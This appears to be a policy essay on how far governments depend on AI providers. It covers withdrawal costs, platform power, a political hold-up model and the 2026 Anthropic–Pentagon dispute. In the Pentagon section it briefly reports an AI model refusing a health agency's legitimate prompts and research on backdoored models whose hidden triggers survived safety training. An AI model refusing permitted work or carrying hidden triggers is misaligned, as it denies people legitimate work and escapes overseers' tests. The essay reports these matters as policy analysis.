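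Staff also have to learn what mistakes the new model makes. A caseworker may know that the old model overlooked handwritten notes, and so always read those herself. The new one may read the notes well but confuse dates. Until she learns this, she will keep checking the notes instead of the dates.

### What a sudden withdrawal would cost

The loss roughly equals the monthly value of the service, times the share of that value a substitute cannot cover, times the months needed to switch.

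In an invented example, a ministry's 20,000 staff use a chatbot to draft emails and summarise documents, which saves them time worth £4 million a month. If the provider withdraws it, another chatbot can do 90 per cent of the work straight away, and the ministry needs a month to set it up fully. The loss is £4 million a month × 0.1 × 1 month, or £400,000.

The same government's benefits agency uses a model that reads medical evidence and drafts decisions on disability claims. This work is worth £10 million a month. Without the model, the remaining caseworkers can handle only 30 per cent of it, and the agency needs nine months to test and approve a new model. The loss over that period is £10 million × 0.7 × 9, or £63 million.

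The benefits model is worth two and a half times as much per month as the chatbot, but losing it costs over 150 times as much, mostly because it is harder to replace. A survey of AI use would wrongly rank the chatbot as the bigger dependency, since thousands of people open it every day and only a small team runs the benefits model.

The amount an agency pays for a model is also a poor guide to how much it depends on the model. Akimitsu uses the example of gallium, a metal that makes up a tiny part of a chip's cost. A large rise in its price barely changes the price of the chip, but a manufacturer that can't get any gallium can't make the chip at all. Suppose the benefits agency pays £500,000 a month for its model. If the provider doubled the price, the agency would pay another £500,000 a month, but if the provider withdrew the model, the agency would lose £7 million a month.

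The agency can reduce its loss by preparing in advance. If it had already tested a second model that could immediately take over 80 per cent of the work, and needed only a month to finish the switch, the loss would fall from £63 million to £2 million. It could also temporarily change its policy, paying claimants a provisional amount and checking their evidence later. If that raised the share of the work it could cover from 30 to 70 per cent, the loss over nine months would be £27 million, plus any overpayments.

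The formula leaves out the cost of the switch and treats every month as equally bad. A claimant might borrow from a friend after one missed payment but lose her home after four. The caseworkers could also get faster with practice, or the backlog could overwhelm them. And a minister may care less about the total than about which voters are affected.

No government appears to publish the two figures that matter most: how long it would need to replace the AI models it uses, and how much of the work its staff could do in the meantime. American agencies publish lists of their AI systems and what each is for, but not how long replacing them would take. The removal of Anthropic's Claude from American military systems in 2026 is a rare public test, but we may learn little about a benefits office from one defence ministry's experience.

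Governments could find out more about how much they depend on AI providers. Since January 2025, European Union law has required banks to have tested plans for leaving the technology suppliers that support their critical functions. A benefits agency could start by switching off its AI model for a day and counting how many claims its staff process.

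## Can a company's users deter regulation without any threat?

Few voters know which model their benefits agency uses, but many would notice if a new law took the AI assistant off their phones. Voters may protect a company from regulation because they like and rely on its service, a form of influence called platform power. They may also protect it because the company built its product so that regulating it would harm them more than they would accept.

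### Users who are also voters

Platform power, as Culpepper and Thelen describe it, works through what politicians expect, like Lindblom's recoil, but politicians fear their voters' anger rather than a loss of investment. Google and Facebook employ relatively few people, and nobody expects either company to stop investing in its platform because of a new law. A minister would worry more about being blamed for breaking something people use every day.

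A large market share is necessary for this kind of power but doesn't guarantee it. People depended on U.S. Steel but felt no affection for it, and they love Lego but can live without it. Culpepper and Thelen argue that people both depend on companies like Amazon and feel affection for them. Electricity companies are indispensable too, but their customers want the state to stop them from overcharging, so a politician can win votes by regulating them.

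Uber, the ride-hailing company, often responded to proposed rules by adding a tab to its app through which riders could complain to the city government. In July 2015, when New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, wanted to limit the growth of its fleet, Uber added a "de Blasio" view that showed riders how long they might have to wait. The city dropped the plan within a week. But in August 2018, when Uber had far more riders, the city council did cap the number of ride-hailing cars. Several drivers had killed themselves that year, and the debate had shifted from riders' waiting times to drivers' pay.

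Uber's victories reflect lobbying as well as platform power, because organising riders' complaints is a form of lobbying. Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers rights in California*, an interview with Thelen, describes how Uber also threatened to leave California in 2020 to persuade voters to pass Proposition 22, which would exempt it from giving drivers employees' rights. About 59 per cent voted for it, after Uber and similar companies spent roughly $200 million on the campaign. We can't tell how much of the result was due to riders' loyalty.

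Amazon also appealed to the public when California made online retailers collect sales tax in 2011. It put millions of dollars into a campaign for a referendum on the law, then called the campaign off in exchange for a one-year delay, which fell well short of a veto.

Users can protect a company only if they vote where the decision is made. Most Airbnb guests don't live in the city they are visiting, which helps explain why New York and Berlin restricted Airbnb more than many cities restricted Uber. Airbnb then took its case to the European Union, whose voters include many more of its guests. AI assistants are more like Uber, because most people use them at home and at work. Even a foreign AI provider has users who vote in the country that wants to regulate it.

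### When users turn against a platform

Culpepper and Thelen expect platform power to collapse when users discover that their interests conflict with the company's, or when something makes people think about an issue as citizens, who care what a company does to their society, rather than as consumers.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, revealed that American and British agencies were collecting data from companies including Google, Facebook and Microsoft. The European Parliament was already working on a privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. Companies had lobbied hard over it, but the public had taken little notice. Europeans now learned that they were giving up privacy when they used free services. Culpepper and Thelen, drawing on a thesis by Agustin Rossi, argue that public outrage at the revelations helped make the law considerably stronger.

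They see a similar split in California in 2018, after people learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. The state legislature drafted and passed a privacy law in a week. But according to a footnote in their article, lawmakers were also hurrying to head off a ballot measure on privacy. The campaign for that measure had started before the scandal, so the scandal may have made the law more popular without being the main reason it passed so quickly.

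In Denmark, Uber's opponents appealed to people as citizens. Taxi companies suggested that Uber was cheap because its drivers evaded tax. The country's largest union paid for comic films about "Poul Uberman", who praises Uber until his colleagues, or his mother-in-law in a nursing home, tell him it is harming the welfare state. The films had more than 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people. Political parties agreed on new taxi rules in February 2017, and Uber closed its Danish service that April.

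Public anger fades, so Culpepper and Thelen expect courts and competition authorities to be a more lasting check. In India, Facebook spent $45 million promoting Free Basics, a free but limited internet service, and urged its users to write to the telecoms regulator. The regulator complained that Facebook was turning the consultation into a "crudely majoritarian and orchestrated opinion poll", and ruled against the service in February 2016.

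### A product built to be hard to regulate

Gratton and Lee (2026), in *Market Power Is Power*, describe a kind of protection that works even if users dislike the company. They call it political hold-up. In their model, a firm develops a new product that harms every voter equally, whether or not they buy it. Regulation would remove the harm but make the product more expensive to produce. Nobody lobbies or misleads anyone. Events happen in this order:

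1. Voters decide whether to regulate the product in advance.
2. The firm chooses a technology and pays to develop it, which it cannot undo.
3. Voters see the technology and decide by simple majority whether to introduce, keep or repeal the regulation.
4. The firm sets its price, and people decide whether to buy.

The initial vote makes no difference, because a simple majority can reverse it later. Voters will then be deciding about the technology that exists, and they may lose more by regulating it than they would have lost by regulating the one they had hoped for. The firm knows this when it chooses what to build.

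Here is an example with invented numbers. The firm can build technology A or technology B. Without regulation, either would do harm worth 1.5 to each voter. The firm earns 5 on every sale and passes all extra costs on to buyers.

| | A, unregulated | A, regulated | B, unregulated | B, regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of production | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Price | 9 | 10 | 9.5 | 14 |
| Harm to each voter | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
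| Price plus harm, for a buyer | 10.5 | 10 | 11 | 14 |
| Buyers per 100 voters | 88 | 72 | 80 | 33 |

If the firm builds A, regulation adds 1 to the price and removes a harm of 1.5, so every voter supports it. If the firm builds B, regulation adds 4.5 to the price. Anyone who would still buy B at a price of 11, which is the unregulated price plus the harm, is better off without regulation. With these numbers, that is 59 of the 100 voters, so the regulation fails. The other 41 either don't buy the product or don't value it enough to put up with the harm.

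The firm expects A to be regulated, sell to 72 people and earn about 360, and B to avoid regulation, sell to 80 people and earn 400. It therefore builds B, although B costs more to make than A when neither is regulated, and far more when both are. The voters together lose about 112 compared with regulated A, while the firm gains only about 38.

Unregulated A would be better than unregulated B for the firm and for every buyer, and no worse for anyone else. But voters can't credibly promise to leave A unregulated, because they would all vote to regulate it once the firm had built it. Gratton and Lee prove more generally that a firm that must win a vote may choose a worse technology than it would if it had the legal right to ignore the voters.

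### Why the firm needs market power

Whether a firm's users can deter regulation without any threat from the firm depends on three things. The first is pass-through, the amount by which the firm's price rises when its costs do. If the firm had to absorb the cost of regulation itself, its customers would have no reason to object.

Market share matters because people who don't buy the product suffer the harm without getting the benefit. If 60 people bought unregulated B instead of 80, only 44 would vote against regulating it.

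The markup is the difference between the price and the cost of producing one more unit. A high markup means the firm can afford to pass up its most profitable technology. It is also a sign that buyers have no close substitute, so more of them will put up with the harm. If 80 people bought B but the firm could charge only 2 above cost, 38 would vote against regulation and the firm would build A.

Economists often measure the markup with the Lerner index, which is the price minus the cost of one more unit, divided by the price. It is zero for a firm that sells at cost, and 0.53 for unregulated B. Gratton and Lee's main result assumes that a 1 per cent rise in price reduces sales by a fixed percentage, whatever the initial price. The firm then avoids regulation if and only if its Lerner index, market share and profits are all large enough. Under this assumption, a higher index also means more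 pass-through. A firm with an index of 0.5 charges twice its cost, so each extra 1 in costs adds 2 to the price.

How many users a firm needs to deter regulation depends on which technologies are available. If every product it could build would be easy to regulate, having many customers won't deter regulation.

Political hold-up is still mainly a theory. Gratton and Lee open their paper by quoting Mark MacGann, Uber's former head of public policy: "We weaponized our customers." But Uber mostly did this by growing quickly and mobilising its riders, not by choosing an inefficient technology to make regulation more painful. Gratton and Lee also suggest that Apple might have an incentive to design the iPhone so that opening it to rival app stores would make it less secure, though they admit that it is hard to know whether Apple's security warnings are true.

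Whether political hold-up amounts to a structural veto is debatable. By the time voters decide about B, most oppose regulation, so a government that drops it is following public opinion. But all 100 voters would have preferred regulated A to what they got. It seems reasonable to count this as a veto if a majority wanted the law before the firm chose its technology and the firm's choice changed their minds.

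### People who use AI want more regulation

If AI companies had strong platform power, the people who used AI most should be the most reluctant to regulate it. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI and Data Centers* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 Americans in October 2026. Daily users were only slightly less likely than people who never used AI to say the government was doing too little to regulate it, at 73 per cent compared with 76 per cent.

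Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66 per cent of Americans want more regulation and 12 per cent want less. Support for more regulation was 62 per cent among frequent users and 57 per cent among people who said they loved the technology. The Annenberg Public Policy Center did find one group, the small number of people who expected AI's effects to be very positive, in which 53 per cent thought the amount of regulation was about right.

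Technology companies were much more popular when Culpepper and Thelen wrote their article. In 2018, platform companies took five of the top six spots in a global brand ranking, and 74 per cent of people in an international survey trusted the technology sector to do what was right. In the October 2026 survey, 71 per cent of Americans did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest when they build data centres. The Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 52 per cent of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while 9 per cent were more excited than concerned.

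Growing use hasn't made AI more popular. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were using AI more but viewing it less favorably. Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes cooled this year after improving for two years, especially among young adults.

This is fairly strong evidence that users don't protect AI companies from regulation in general, though they might still protect them from a ban. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* describes a poll in which likely voters preferred required safeguards both to no regulation and to a ban on more powerful systems. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and mentioning bioweapons in its description of the safeguards probably made them more popular.

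Politicians may also ignore an opinion that voters don't act on. Only 21 per cent of Navigator Research's respondents put AI among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to work on, though that was three times the share in December 2025. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39 per cent of adults trust neither party to handle AI well. A voter who trusts neither party has little reason to switch between them over AI.

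The polls are weaker evidence against political hold-up, because they usually ask about regulation without saying what it would cost. In the example, all 100 voters would support regulation before the firm had built anything, but 59 would reject it once B was on sale. A small cost lowered support in a Politico poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, where 37 per cent would support a new data centre in their area, but only 23 per cent would if it added $5 a month to their energy bill. To test the theory, pollsters would need to ask AI users whether they would accept a safety rule that made their assistant $5 a month more expensive.

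### Would users miss one provider?

A single AI provider probably has too few devoted users to win a vote this way. By mid-2025, only about a third of American adults had ever used ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot. That share has surely grown, but people who use a chatbot occasionally are unlikely to vote to protect it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that the most common uses were work and searching for information, and people can do both with a rival product.

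Some users become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people complained that it brought the model back for paying customers within days. But when OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said only 0.1 per cent of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. The users who complained were also angry with OpenAI, not with a government.

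At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country. Deputy Prime Minister Matteo Salvini called the order disproportionate, but the authority kept it in place for four weeks, until OpenAI gave users more information and more control over their data. This fits Culpepper and Thelen's view that independent regulators are less sensitive to users than politicians are, but it is a small test, because far fewer people relied on chatbots in 2023 than do now.

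A choice of providers helps users less if a law applies to all of them. If every provider had built something like technology B, regulation would make every assistant expensive at once. But a developer that built something like A could expect voters to regulate, and would then take customers from its rivals. Gratton and Lee warn that firms could prevent this by forming a "political cartel", in which they agree on an industry standard that commits them all to B. The large AI developers already work together on safety standards, and a competition authority could check whether those standards make future rules needlessly expensive to follow.

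### What a safety rule would cost users

Many proposed safety rules would probably add little to the price of AI. Testing a model before its release costs roughly the same however many people use it. Suppose a testing rule costs a developer with 50 million subscribers $100 million a year. Even if the developer passed on the whole cost, each subscriber would pay about 17 cents more a month. In Gratton and Lee's model, the price wouldn't change at all, because it depends on the cost of serving one more customer, which testing doesn't change.

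Rules that require a developer to check every answer could cost more, but how much depends on the technology. In 2025 Anthropic reported that filters to stop its model from helping people make weapons added about 24 per cent to its computing costs. By early 2026 it had developed a version that added about 1 per cent. If computing accounts for $10 of a $20 monthly subscription, the cost of the filters fell from about $2.40 to 10 cents. A developer that wanted to deter regulation would have had a reason to keep the more expensive version.

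Most people who use chatbots pay nothing, so they would notice a loss of quality or a delay sooner than a higher price. Gratton and Lee show that hold-up can also work through lost quality or delay, if the firm chooses a technology that it can't sell under the regulation, or can't sell until it has spent months adapting it. For example, a developer might train a model on personal data that it can't remove without starting again. If parliament later banned the use of that data, the developer would have to withdraw the model while it trained another. Gratton and Lee note that AI regulation has mostly come after the technology, which gives developers time to make choices like this.

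However, the firm in their model chooses its technology only once, whereas AI developers release new models every few months. If the numbers in the example are monthly, and voters regulate B anyway, and the firm needs six months to replace it with A, then someone who keeps buying the product pays 14 a month for those six months instead of bearing 11 in price and harm. After that she pays 10, so she breaks even two years after the regulation began and gains from then on. If the firm needed three years to switch, she would break even nine years after the switch. Voters therefore have more reason to hold out against a company that can retrain its model quickly.

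### Laws that are harder to repeal

A simple majority can undo its own laws, so Gratton and Lee recommend laws that need a larger majority both to pass and to repeal, such as constitutional amendments and some international treaties. The required majority must be larger than the share of voters the firm can turn against regulation, but smaller than the share who want regulation at the start. In the example, the firm can turn 59 per cent of voters against regulation. If repeal needed a two-thirds majority, the regulation would survive, and the firm would build A. All 100 voters would gain from such a law, so it would pass.

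Delegating the decision to experts isn't enough, because a majority can abolish their agency. Gratton and Lee argue that an independent authority would work if abolishing it required a larger majority and its mandate was strict enough. If it covered many industries, it might attract enough support even if regulating any one of them would not.

Independent oversight of AI is popular in the United States. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74 per cent of voters want a bipartisan government agency to regulate it. When Navigator Research asked people to choose up to three bodies they trusted most to regulate AI, 48 per cent chose independent experts and 21 per cent chose AI companies. But voters who want an agency may not want one that the next Congress can't easily abolish.

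The main objection to these remedies is that they also bind future majorities that have good reasons to change the law. Under a two-thirds rule, 34 per cent of voters can keep a law that the other 66 per cent want to repeal. This is true whether a company's choice of technology has left the 66 per cent no good alternative or they have learned that the danger was smaller than they thought. The problem is particularly relevant to AI laws, because their details can go out of date quickly. California's 2025 safety law, for example, covers models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing, the state will need to lower that threshold, which would be much harder if it were in the constitution.

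Companies could use the same device to protect themselves. Gratton and Lee point out that voters could pass a law against regulation and require a large majority to repeal it. If repeal needed two-thirds of voters, a company would need to keep only a third on its side instead of half.

A protected authority can adjust technical details that would be harder to change in a constitution, but voters would find it hard to remove the authority if it made bad decisions or grew too close to the industry. A compromise would be to protect a law or an authority for five years, then let a simple majority repeal it. Five years would cover several generations of AI models, but a developer could still build something like B in the fifth year and wait for the protection to expire.

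## Could Anthropic's refusal bind the Pentagon?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its Claude models for two purposes. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. The dispute is the clearest public test so far of what happens when a government relies on an AI provider that rejects its terms.

### From a $200 million contract to a ban

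American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. The fullest account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out facts that the two sides mostly did not dispute. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The company's usage policy for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human making the decision. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while these limits were in force.

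That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove all its limits and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its limits but kept those two. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued about them by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated when they wrote the existing laws. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. On 9 January Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI.

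Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said the department had many other suppliers and that no supplier would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilising industry, to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei replied in public that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

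About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and told every company that did business with the military to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

That night OpenAI announced that the Pentagon could use its models on classified networks for all lawful purposes. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Those terms sound much like what Anthropic had wanted. The main difference was who would set the limits. OpenAI's agreement referred to existing laws and Pentagon policies, whereas Anthropic wanted limits that would apply whatever the law allowed. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards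 were "safety theater". OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance a few days later, after heavy criticism.

Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close", but they did not reach an agreement.

### What Anthropic could switch off

In his memo justifying the designation, Michael accused Anthropic of seeking an "operational veto" and warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

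Anthropic said in evidence to the California court that once the department has installed Claude, the company cannot alter it, shut it down or see what officers ask it. By its account, the company trains a model and hands it over to the department or a contractor. The department and its cloud suppliers test the model on prompts that resemble real tasks, and install it only if they are satisfied. After that the model doesn't change. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a new model, which the department would also test before deciding whether to install it.

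The two limits were only promises by the customer. If officers had broken them, Anthropic would probably not have found out. SpaceX was in a much stronger position when it refused to extend Starlink's coverage to Crimea, because it ran the network itself.

The government did not contest this evidence, but it changed its argument. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might well shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risks of new versions. By the summer the government's lawyers told Lin that the danger was Anthropic secretly "poisoning" a future model, and that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". Lin found nothing to suggest that the company planned to poison a model. The government also conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

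Hidden behaviour in a future model is a reasonable worry, but any developer could build such a model, including a developer that had accepted "all lawful uses". In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models to behave normally until they saw a particular trigger. They found that standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour, and tests that left out the trigger would have missed it.

A model can also refuse a task without anyone planning sabotage. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and the agency fixed the problem. A commander would not want to discover such a refusal during a battle. Testing makes this less likely but cannot cover every situation.

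The closest evidence of an operational veto is a remark that Michael attributed to Anthropic's leaders. He said they told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Officers in a hurry might then have had to choose between waiting for an answer and breaking the contract, but the model would have kept working if they had not called.

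Anthropic could effectively withhold only its next model. The Pentagon could keep using the old one, but at the current pace of progress that model would be well behind the best models within a year.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. One law, from 2010, defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader and covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or otherwise manipulate its design.

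Lin blocked the measures temporarily in March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. She found that the government had breached the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and the Fifth by giving the company no notice or chance to respond. In her view, a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms is not an adversary plotting sabotage. She also found that the required risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it himself while he was negotiating with Anthropic. She rejected the company's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

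The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, heard the challenge under the 2018 law (No. 26-1049). In April it refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. On 25 September it ruled 2–1 for the government.

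Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it doing authorised work, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. He also worried that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority rejected the claim that Hegseth had retaliated against Anthropic for its views.

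Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk. At the hearing in May, she had called the department's actions a "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*).

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (2010) | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (2018) |
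| Who might pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Other measures under challenge | Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings | None |
| Result | For Anthropic on almost every claim | For the government, 2–1 |
| Practical effect | Civilian agencies may use Claude, and contractors may deal with Anthropic outside their defence work | The Pentagon may remove Claude and keep it out of defence work |

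The rulings differ partly because the laws are worded differently, and a stubborn supplier fits more easily under "any person" than under "adversary". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the D.C. Circuit for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's statements suggested it had other threats in mind. The judges also disagreed about how much evidence the government needed. Lin wanted a concrete reason to suspect sabotage, while the D.C. Circuit majority accepted a reasonable fear.

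Neither ruling has ended the dispute. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the petition, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was likely to appeal the California ruling.

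### How hard Claude was to replace

Civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The health department told its staff on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The department was apparently working out what relied on Claude only after it had to stop using the model.

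The Pentagon gave itself much longer. On 5 March its chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September. According to press reports, she would consider exemptions for critical missions with no workable alternative. The department was still removing Claude when the D.C. Circuit ruled on 25 September, nearly seven months after the ban. The lawsuits, rather than technical difficulty, may have caused some of the delay.

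Intelligence analysis and targeting seem to have been the hardest work to move to another model. Until shortly before the dispute, Claude was the only frontier model available on the military's classified networks. The software company Palantir had built it into Maven, a system that commanders use to analyse intelligence and choose targets. According to press reports in March, Palantir would have to rebuild workflows in Maven for another model, and security approvals could take many months. Some staff reportedly went back to searching data by hand in the meantime.

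The United States began striking Iran on 28 February, the day after the ban, and commanders still used Claude to assess intelligence and identify targets, according to press reports. In April the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, also reportedly began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills. Lin treated this continued cooperation as evidence that officials did not see the company as a saboteur, and it is also evidence that they found its models hard to give up.

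Losing the contract itself would have cost Anthropic at most $100 million a year, less than 1 per cent of its annualised revenue in February 2026. Hegseth's order to contractors was far more dangerous. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the Pentagon and rent computing power to Anthropic. If they had obeyed the order literally, Anthropic could have lost the computers it needs to train and run Claude. But the government later conceded that the order had no basis in law.

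Anthropic told the court that the measures, if they took full effect, would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars overall in 2026. The government pointed out that the company's revenue had kept growing. Lin gave this little weight because her March injunction had protected Anthropic for most of that time. The company may still lose business that neither ruling forbids, since lawyers advised contractors after the September decision to consider dropping its products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

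The Pentagon's losses are harder to measure. It had to rebuild and retest systems during a war, and it gave up a product that its secretary admired. But it soon had other suppliers, announcing agreements in May with several companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, for AI on its classified networks.

### A refused contract is not a veto

A provider has a structural veto only if a government gives up a policy because it depends on that provider. The Pentagon instead dropped Anthropic and kept "any lawful use" as its rule for AI contracts, which other developers accepted. Anthropic had openly said which uses it would not support, and had offered to help with the move to a competitor. When Lin blocked the measures in March, she wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order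 Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reports.

It isn't clear that the government wanted to do either of the things Anthropic refused to support. The Pentagon's spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. The dispute was mostly about who had the authority to decide. That matters a good deal to a military, but a company cannot veto a policy the government has not adopted.

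The result could have been different if every leading developer had insisted on the same two limits. The department would then have had to accept them, use an open-weight model or try to force a company to give way. Staff could push their companies toward such a shared position. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, but OpenAI signed with the Pentagon anyway.

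The government may have gained more power to deter companies than Anthropic gained over the government. Trade associations told Lin that their members now feared similar treatment. A supplier that expects a designation may drop its own limits before anyone asks it to. This is also an anticipated reaction, but here the company gives way to the government.

### Who should set the limits?

The case for the Pentagon is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier cannot become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". The case is also practical, because "mass surveillance" has no precise legal meaning and a supplier that prohibits it may also want to decide what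 counts. If a system combined models from four companies, each with its own limits, officers would need to check all four sets before acting.

However, this doesn't mean that every company must sell its products for every lawful purpose. Google declined to renew its Project Maven contract in 2018 after its employees protested, and the Pentagon carried on with other suppliers. In her March order, Lin (2026) left the Pentagon free to replace Anthropic by lawful means. Elections are also a weak check on classified programmes, because voters can't punish a government for surveillance they don't know about.

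Supporters of Anthropic's refusal can go further and argue that it protects democracy. A government that could monitor all its critics cheaply might be much harder to vote out. If a supplier publicly refuses to help, voters at least learn that there is an issue to debate. The company's supporters include a former CIA director, retired security officials and Catholic theologians, who all urged the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

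But this argument would also protect refusals that its supporters oppose. Suppose the only developer whose model could detect complex tax fraud refused to let the government use it on rich people. Its executives might be as sincere as Amodei, but they would be blocking a law that voters had chosen. A supplier's right to refuse is easiest to defend when the government has an alternative. Without one, the same refusal could become a structural veto, however good the reasons for it.

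Another view is that Congress should settle the question, not Hegseth or Amodei. The phrase "any lawful use" leaves a lot to the executive where few laws apply. For example, the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, is a directive that the department itself can rewrite. If Congress turned Anthropic's two limits into law, as a bill that Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in March 2026 was meant to do, "any lawful use" would no longer include the uses they prohibit. The limits would apply to all suppliers, who would not need their own clauses. If Congress instead debated those uses and explicitly allowed them, Anthropic could still decline to take part, but it could no longer argue that the law had failed to keep up.

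Legislation takes time, and the military is buying AI now. Until Congress acts, officials and companies will keep setting the limits in contracts that the public often can't read. Either side can try to change those limits whenever a contract comes up for renewal.

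## When would an AI provider's threat to withdraw be credible?

To block a law by threatening to withdraw, a provider would have to convince the government that it would leave and that losing it would do more harm than giving up the law. Anthropic, by contrast, offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier rather than threatening to leave it stranded.

An AI provider's threat to withdraw over a policy is credible if withdrawing would hurt the company less than the policy would. The threat works if withdrawal would also hurt the government more than giving up the policy would. A company can easily meet one condition and fail the other.

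### One provider, then a rival

In an invented example, a country's only AI provider expects to earn £500 million there over five years. Parliament is considering a liability law that would cost the provider £600 million over the same period, so the provider would do better to leave. The government values the law at £1 billion but drops it, because ministries and businesses would lose £1.6 billion before they could replace the provider. That estimate is based on what the service is worth, how much of it substitutes could cover, and how long switching would take.

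Now suppose a rival with spare capacity also serves the country. Most customers could move to it quickly, so losing the first provider would cost the country only £300 million. The provider would lose more than before, because the rival could use its new income to compete harder in other countries. If that extra competition costs the provider another £200 million, it does better to stay.

| Invented figures, over five years | No rival | A rival with spare capacity |
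|---|---|---|
| Provider's loss if it stays under the law | £600m | £600m |
| Provider's loss if it withdraws | £500m | £700m |
| Value of the law to the government | £1bn | £1bn |
| Country's loss if the provider withdraws | £1.6bn | £300m |
| Result | The government drops the law | The law passes and the provider stays |

The rival has to obey the law too, but two-thirds of the £600 million is a fixed cost. With twice the customers, the rival would earn £1 billion and pay £800 million. Each provider would therefore like the other to leave first.

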